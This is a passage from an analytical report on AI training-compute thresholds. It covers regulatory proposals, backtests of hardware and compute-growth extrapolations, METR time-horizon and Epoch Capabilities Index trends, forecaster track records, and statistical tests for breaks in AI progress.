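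A very large M would push the threshold towards zero if nothing else mattered. But F is much higher for a ban than for a review, which helps to explain why three of the proposals set a lower threshold for monitoring. Enforcement also limits how low a threshold can be. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s but may fail to spot smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP at the same utilization.

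Miotti and Aguirre would also cap the speed of computing clusters. A cluster running at Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At Miotti's cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, it would take more than three years, which would give inspectors much longer to notice.

Better algorithms would undermine all of these levels. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. Without those restrictions, if efficiency tripled every year, the clusters that inspectors need to monitor would shrink to a third of their size each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Their proposal would use the law to keep the relation between compute and capability fairly stable, so the threshold's reliability would depend on how well the research restrictions worked.

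### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but should not alone determine what safeguards a model needs. Kumar and Manning agree, arguing that compute correlates with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs to AI development, such as the quality of data or ideas. Developers also have to plan their compute budget before training starts, so the filter can work before the model exists.

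Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can only find the dangers that testers think of. Compute gives some warning about the others if unknown dangers also become more likely as models grow.

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Compute thresholds also don't account for what developers can gain after training by giving a model more computation for each answer (inference compute). Ansari finds no obligation on inference compute in the AI Act, the revoked US order or the UK's non-statutory code.

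Other critics cited by Ansari list four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an already trained model, or use far more inference compute than usual. Ansari suggests that extra inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. This hundredfold difference is an illustration, and it is larger than the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI measured for the first reasoning models.

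However, a tenfold gain is enough for a model below the EU's threshold to match one well above it. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP and adds reasoning training that uses a tenth as much compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the result could match a non-reasoning model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, with a total training compute of only 5.5×10^24 FLOP. The company would probably not count as the model's developer either, because the EU's indicative test, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

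Defenders reply that the threshold needn't be used alone. The Commission can designate a model below it by considering, among other things, the model's autonomy, its number of users and the tools it can use. This would catch some models the threshold misses, but only after officials had noticed them, so it loses the advantage of acting before training. Some researchers whom Ansari describes as more sympathetic to thresholds want to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari also keeps thresholds as a pre-screen.

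Hooker's two objections have different consequences. If more compute often fails to bring more capability, no compute threshold will work. If the relation between compute and capability is unstable but larger models are still generally more capable, regulators can keep adjusting the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. Because the threshold would then have some of the same weaknesses as the tests, they also want a large safety margin.

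Evidence in earlier sections suggests that this second problem is serious for models whose compute differs by up to about a factor of ten, and much less serious when it differs by a factor of a hundred. A threshold can therefore serve as a filter if it is set far enough below the models of concern, but a lower threshold requires more reviews. Kumar and Manning count 4 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would have meant reviewing 13 times as many notable models.

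### Thresholds based on capability tests

In their own safety frameworks, AI developers mostly use thresholds based on capability rather than compute. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines that level by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition doesn't depend on training compute, so testers will still detect a model that reaches the level through a more efficient algorithm or longer reasoning, as long as they use the same methods a real attacker would.

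That condition is hard to meet. A model may do poorly in a test because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time, and someone else may later show that it can do more. A developer can test partly trained versions of a model, but can't test it before training begins. Developers also run many of the tests themselves and have a commercial interest in the results, whereas an inspector could check a FLOP count against chip and power records.

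The AI Act can use both compute and capability thresholds. Its underlying criterion is capability, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets that criterion. The European Commission can add benchmarks by the same procedure it would use to change the compute threshold. Article 51 does not yet name a benchmark or a passing score, so training compute remains its only numerical test of capability.

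## Testing extrapolations of hardware trends

Compute thresholds, including legal ones, begin to matter when models cross them, so forecasters need to know how far off their assumed growth rates for computing usually are. The growth rate is the easiest part of a threshold forecast to test because hardware cost records go back decades.

The standard test is a backtest, in which a researcher picks a past year, fits a trend to the data before it and forecasts the later values. The error is the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, so a forecast three times too high counts the same as one three times too low. The researcher repeats this for every possible year, then compares the average error with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that an older and slower trend will continue. Fitting all the data at once does not test a trend's forecasts, because a flexible formula can match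 the past closely and still forecast badly.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran such tests on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time:

c = c0 × e^(−rt).

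Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units produced so far:

c = c1 × x^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but made such large errors on the hidden data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

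The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If x grows as e^(st), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with r = w × s. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount, so averaging their forecasts does little to reduce the error.

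Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes, which could soon happen with AI chips. Chip performance per dollar has been growing 1.49× a year and the computing power sold 2.5× a year, which implies an exponent w of ln 1.49/ln 2.5, or about 0.44, in Wright's law. If spending on chips stayed at its 2025 level, performance per dollar would be about seven times better after five years under Moore's law, but only about twice as good under Wright's law, because cumulative production would grow more slowly. This calculation is crude, since AI chips also benefit from experience making other chips. But the flat-spending dates given earlier for matching all human brains assumed Moore's law, and they could be far too early if Wright's law is more accurate. Nagy and colleagues could not settle which law is right, because their data had too few cases in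 which production stopped growing exponentially.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises prices one year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line.

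To forecast t years ahead from m yearly changes, one starts at the latest value and adds t times the average change. The variance of the error is

K² × (t + t²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, so more past data does not reduce it. The second comes from estimating the average change from a limited record. It grows with the square of the forecast horizon and becomes the larger term once the horizon is longer than the record.

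For computer hardware, K is 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. With K at 0.3, ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8. The standard deviation is 1.34, and e^1.34 is about 3.8, so the true value should fall within a factor of 3.8 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice what the formula gives. A good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. A version of the model with correlated shocks matched the observed errors well. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

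The error in the crossing date is the logarithmic error in the forecast value divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table gives date errors for a quantity that grows 1.49× a year, with K = 0.3 and ten years of past data.

| Years ahead | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, correlated shocks | Error in the crossing date, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 years |
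| 5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 3.8 | 6 | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 10 | 23 | 8 years |

Faster growth shrinks the error in the date when the mistake is in the threshold level, but it does little to shrink the error from extrapolating the trend, because technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76r, where r is the yearly rate of improvement. Dividing the forecast error by r gives an error in the date of about 0.8 × √(t + t²/m) years for anything that improves as fast as computer hardware. With ten years of data and a ten-year wait, the uncertainty is three to four years, or somewhat more with correlated shocks, whether the quantity doubles every year or every two years.

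### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known extrapolation of AI training compute did much worse than this. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

OpenAI wrote that the trend could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used many more chips to run finished models than to train new ones, and could switch some of those chips to training. OpenAI added that past trends are not enough to predict how long this one would last.

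Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that the cost of computing was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so growth in compute of about tenfold a year had to come mainly from larger budgets, which even the richest companies could not keep increasing for long. Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute argued that if recent progress had needed much more compute than people realised, each doubling had achieved less than they thought, and the trend was a reason to expect human-level AI later.

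The table extends OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero, at about 2×10^23 FLOP in October 2017. As a baseline, it also extends the two-year doubling that OpenAI found for 1959 to 2012.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Forecast, doubling every 3.4 months | Forecast, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3×10^23 | 10^26 | 5×10^23 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 10^29 | 10^24 |
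| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 3×10^31 | 3×10^24 |

OpenAI's trend was too high by a factor of about 370 in 2020 and nearly 70,000 in 2025. The baseline, which ignores the boom, was also far off in 2025, too low by a factor of about 170, but its error was only about half as large on a logarithmic scale.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's original estimate, and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both OpenAI's estimate and Lyzhov's conclusion to small samples and to the very large models that companies began to train in 2015 and 2016, starting with AlphaGo. These models make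 growth look too fast when a trend ends on one and too slow when it begins on one.

AlphaGo Zero was an especially poor end point, because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI therefore left it out when refitting the trend in May 2024. Compute for the ten largest models had grown 5.3× a year since 2010, but only 4.2× a year after about 2018. With the AlphaGo systems included, the later rate is 3.3×. All three rates come from the same database, yet a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.5 years at the highest and 7.7 years at the lowest.

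Epoch AI tentatively suggests that training compute grew faster before 2018 because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Researchers could increase compute quickly by using more of that hardware, until training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. If so, OpenAI measured the growth rate while researchers were catching up with existing hardware, then projected it into a period when developers had to pay for new machines.

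Farmer and Lafond's formula would have given some warning that OpenAI's trend, based on about five years of tenfold growth, was a poor guide to the next eight. If the relation between K and growth held at such a fast rate, an error of one standard deviation after nearly eight years would be a factor of about 4,000, and the actual error was only about 1.3 standard deviations. This is a loose check, because the relation comes from the costs of technologies that improved far more slowly.

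### Later forecasts of compute, price and spending

Epoch AI recommended 4–5× a year as the baseline for future growth. As support, it showed that growth at these rates from GPT-3 roughly matched the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI had estimated the rates from data that included those models, so this isn't a full backtest. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the largest. Those rates put the largest training run of March 2023 between about 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, at 2×10^25 FLOP, was near the middle of that range, but the range spans nearly a factor of ten after less than three years of extrapolation.

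Grok 4 came out after the recommendation, so it provides a real test of the extrapolation. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5×10^25 FLOP in December 2023, growth of 4–5× a year gives between 4×10^26 and 6×10^26 FLOP by July 2025. The estimate for Grok 4 is 5×10^26 FLOP, which falls within this range, though it is only one data point at a horizon of 19 months.

It may not be possible to test the trend over a longer period. It implies runs of 3×10^27 to 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026, while Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers disclose so little that the lack of a public estimate that large doesn't show whether growth has slowed.

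Forecasts of compute prices have been wrong in both directions. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was far too optimistic, but growth has recently been faster than many expected. Cotra's assumption about chip prices implies that compute per dollar grows 1.32× a year, and the trends AI Impacts measured in 2017 imply 1.15× to 1.26×. The recent figure is 1.49×, but it covers only the period since 2023 and averages over very uneven progress. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only one year of data could have concluded that progress had stopped or that it had become twice as fast.

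The largest recent errors in forecasting spending were underestimates. In the summer of 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest, predicted the cost of the most expensive training run. Even the high end of their forecasts for 2025 was about $70 million, with more than six years until the next doubling. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in 2022. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. At that rate, $50 million in 2022 becomes about $690 million in 2025, roughly ten times the forecasters' high end. Cotra's assumption of $1 billion was much closer to that figure.

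Carey was right that growth depended on spending, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. But anyone who inferred that growth would soon return to the pace at which chip prices improved underestimated how much companies would spend once the models earned money. Spending is harder to extrapolate than hardware costs, which have a long statistical record, because it depends on the decisions of a few companies and their investors.

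### What could bend the curve

The leading AI supercomputers became 2.5× faster each year from 2019, while training compute grew almost 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth would drop from 4.8× to about 2.8× a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take nearly nine years instead of six. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

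The largest contribution, about 40% by Epoch AI's estimate, came from using more chips, which requires more spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Three more years of 4× growth would bring that to about $2.5 trillion a year, more than twice OpenAI's 2018 figure for the entire world's hardware budget. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by February 2026 it had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, which is growth of about 1.6× a year. Unless revenue grows extraordinarily fast, growth in training spending has to slow within a few years.

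Physical supply could slow growth in training compute sooner. In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. New designs can sometimes avoid such bottlenecks. Groq's chips, for example, keep their memory on the processor and use no high-bandwidth memory. Limited power is harder to design around, and Epoch AI expected it to limit scaling first in its study of scaling to 2030. Developers also need chips to serve users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a developer might earn more by serving customers than by training a larger model.

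A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can replace part of the extrapolation with construction plans. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opened before then, the computing power of the largest site would grow about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since August 2024. Plans can slip or expand, but forecasters can use them to see a slowdown coming before it shows up in a fitted trend.

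A pause in training differs from a shortage because suppliers can keep delivering chips. If they do, a developer that stops training for six months can resume with a larger cluster and might return to the old trend. If the pause also stops construction, each later threshold will be crossed about six months late. With growth of 5× a year, the largest run at any later date would be less than half the size it would otherwise have been. A trend fitted to past data cannot be used to predict whether governments or developers will order a pause.

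Most forecasters, including Kumar and Manning, still assume rapid growth for the next few years. Epoch AI expects current trends in training compute, cost and power to continue through 2030.

### What a correct crossing date shows

The growth rate is the most reliable part of a threshold forecast over short periods. Forecasts based on several years of data on comparable models have been accurate to within about a year for crossings two or three years away. For crossings ten years away, even ordinary hardware costs imply an error of three to five years. Training compute is less predictable than hardware costs because part of its growth comes from higher spending and longer training runs, neither of which can keep growing at its recent rate.

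Even a perfect forecast of compute does not test whether compute predicts capability. A forecaster in May 2020 who applied the two earlier growth rates to GPT-3 would have expected a 10^25 FLOP training run between March 2022 and June 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the forecast would have been correct, but it would have been equally correct if GPT-4 had been no more capable than GPT-3.

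## Testing extrapolations of capability trends and looking for breaks

Testing whether capability follows compute requires a measure of capability that covers many years, but the best models approach full marks on most single benchmarks within a few years. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index last longer, so researchers can use either one to check whether an earlier trend predicted the capabilities of later models and whether the trend has changed slope.

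### How METR and Epoch AI measure capability

METR's current test suite has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To find how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and averages the successful times, or estimates the time if it has none. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR (2026) explains:

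p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t to complete, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of roughly 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6, which puts its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes.

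A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being even on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score them, and they need little knowledge of any wider project, so they leave out much of what makes real work hard.

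The Epoch Capabilities Index combines at least four benchmark scores per model, from more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI (2026). It grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues described earlier. The method gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, chosen so that the predicted scores

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

come as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but these numbers only fix the scale. Nothing guarantees that ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. This matters for finding breaks, because stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating one.

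### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2025, METR's Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later, which is time for five doublings, so the trend predicts

3.5 × 2^5 = 112 minutes.

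METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, more than six times the forecast. Growing that much in 35 months takes one doubling every 4.6 months.

This is a crude test, because any error in GPT-4's horizon carries over into the forecast. METR revised that horizon to 3.5 minutes in January 2026. The original figure was 5.4 minutes, which would have given a forecast of nearly three hours. A forecaster in March 2025 would more sensibly have started from the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. One year of growth at the same rate gives a forecast of 3.3 hours, which is still too low, but only by a factor of 3.7.

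The measurement for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. Opus 4.6's horizon also drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. A rough correction for errors in the task times reduces that to 5 hours 20 minutes, only 1.6 times the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The seven-month trend was fairly clearly too slow, but it is unclear by how much.

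A model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model solves more tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Results on tasks longer than 30 hours could correct this, but the suite has none.

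The original paper mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised data, the faster rate was a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of 5 to 16 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of 12. A forecaster who used only recent data would therefore have done better here, whereas OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation of training compute was badly wrong because it projected a recent boom forward. These cases don't establish how much history a forecaster should use.

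### How the doubling time depends on the years fitted

The table uses the doubling times from METR (2026), the announcement of the revised suite. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work).

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite | Wait for a one-month horizon |
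|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | 2.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× | 1.4 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | 0.9 years |

The writer Poleg reports a later fit to 26 models that gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so the long and short records still differ.

METR's revision of its task suite made the growth in time horizons since 2023 look about 20% faster, though the models hadn't changed. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The estimates for GPT-4 fell, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The original suite had especially few tasks of the lengths that mattered most. The best models' horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range in 2025, and *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of that length in the suite.

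The human times are another weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. If every task time were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. But METR thinks it has probably overestimated the times for its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated. This would make recent growth look too fast.

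Treating each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step is also misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises again. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the low end of the flat range, so steady gains in ability would have made the horizon grow faster while later models passed through that range.

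### How forecasters scored

Researchers can check people's forecasts as well as trend lines. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
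| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
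| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72% around the time of the survey. The forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median forecaster expected about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual public concern.

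These results are little help in predicting when AI will transform the economy, since people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when that will happen. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later did slightly better on the survey, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

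The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and found an error in the other direction. In early 2026 the group estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. That figure is an average across categories of prediction; averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of them were about compute. By mid-2026, after dropping some older predictions, the group estimated 70–90%.

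Panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute have mostly made forecasts that were too low. Participants in its 2022 tournament underestimated the cost of the largest training run by a factor of ten. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help novices with biological work. Whether forecasts were too high or too low therefore depends on who made them. None of these exercises included a question about whether progress would change at a stated level of compute, so none tested a threshold.

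### Why searching for a break finds too many

The simplest break test fits a line that can bend once:

S = a + m × t + e × max(0, t − τ).

In this model, a capability score changes over time with slope m before a possible break at date τ and slope m + e afterwards. If the researcher fixed τ before seeing the data, an ordinary significance test can show whether e differs from zero. When there is no break, the test will still report one about 5% of the time.

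Researchers usually don't know τ, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%. One remedy is to simulate many series with a constant slope and the same amount of noise as the actual data, search each for its best break, and count how often the search finds a bend at least as large as the one in the actual data.

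The simulated noise has to resemble the real noise. If shocks to progress are permanent, as they seem to be for hardware costs, a series will sometimes stay above its earlier trend for a year or two by chance. A test that treats each model as an independent deviation from a fixed line will wrongly flag these periods as breaks.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI used a search of this kind to estimate that its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test, which compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI backtested each curve, adding one observation at a time, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

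Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the change remains uncertain.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them for such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break hard to detect.

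A backtest doesn't fully protect against choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data, and Epoch AI had already noticed both the acceleration and the arrival of reasoning models. Part of the effect on METR's measure may also come from the flat stretch that Fithian found, since horizons went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, mostly within that stretch. The flat stretch can't explain the acceleration in the index or in mathematics.

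Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning arrived together, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. The timing does not quite fit, because OpenAI did not release the full version of o1 until December 2024, eight months after the estimated break. The gap may come from the fitting method, which requires the two trend lines to meet and so can represent a sudden jump only by changing slope before it.

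*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget. If reasoning instead permanently changed how fast models improve, the faster growth should continue.

A training compute threshold is the least convincing explanation for the break in 2024. GPT-4 had passed 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, and no known model of 2024 used more compute than Gemini Ultra did in December 2023. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP did grow, from 4 at the end of 2023 to about 23 a year later, which could matter if progress depends on how many developers have large models. But DeepSeek-R1 used reasoning to nearly match the frontier with only 4×10^24 FLOP, so the gains from reasoning did not require 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement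 learning compute could still have a threshold, but too few public estimates exist to look for one.

### A test for a compute level

All eight of Epoch AI's curves describe how capability changes with time, and none includes training compute. They can show that progress sped up, but not that it did so because models reached a certain size. No study described so far has tested that directly. A suitable test would start by publishing a compute level C*, a measure of capability and a rule for what counts as a crossing, all before the relevant models come out. Researchers would then fit

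S = a + k ln F + m × t + d × max(0, ln(F/C*)),

where F is a model's training compute. As in the equation from Ho and colleagues, k is the gain from compute and m is the yearly gain from better methods. If the threshold is real, d is positive, because extra compute brings more capability above C* than below it.

Researchers should also fit the time-based formula to the same models, with τ set to the date when a new method appeared. They can then combine the two formulas to see whether the bend depends on compute or on date. This works only if some models passed C* before τ and others were still below it after τ.

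Next, the researchers would repeat the test at placebo levels, where there is no particular reason to expect a transition. If C* were no different from 19 placebo levels, it would have about a one in twenty chance of producing the largest d. The placebos have to be well spaced, because levels close to C* divide the models in almost the same way and would produce a similar d. Finally, the threshold formula has to predict the performance of new models better than the same formula without the last term. Otherwise the plain trend is the better forecast, even if d looks significant in the old data.

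Errors in compute estimates could hide the expected effect. If k is 0.168, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the gain from compute doubles above C*, a model trained with ten times C* would score about 0.39 points more than the plain trend predicts, equal to the gain from 1.3 years of better methods. But if the estimate of the model's compute is wrong by a factor of 3, the prediction is off by 0.18 points, nearly half the effect. With GPT-4's factor of 31, the error is 0.58 points, larger than the effect.

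This problem is getting worse because developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2025. There are also few models to study. Kumar and Manning expect only about two above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and METR's revised series began with 14 models, of which 11 set a record when they came out. These models are not independent observations, because models from the same developer share data and methods, and competitors copy successful ideas.

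The measures are also nearing their upper limit. METR wrote in a February 2026 progress report that its revised suite was "nearly saturated", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If models solve nearly every task, progress can appear to slow even while it is accelerating. Adding harder tasks just as models pass C* can also create an apparent change in AI capability that is really due to the new tasks. Even well within the suite's range, short-term changes are hard to detect. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

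### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A break could also come when AI becomes good enough to help with AI research, as in Davidson's model, regardless of how much compute that took. In 2026, researchers found the first substantial evidence of this.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain.

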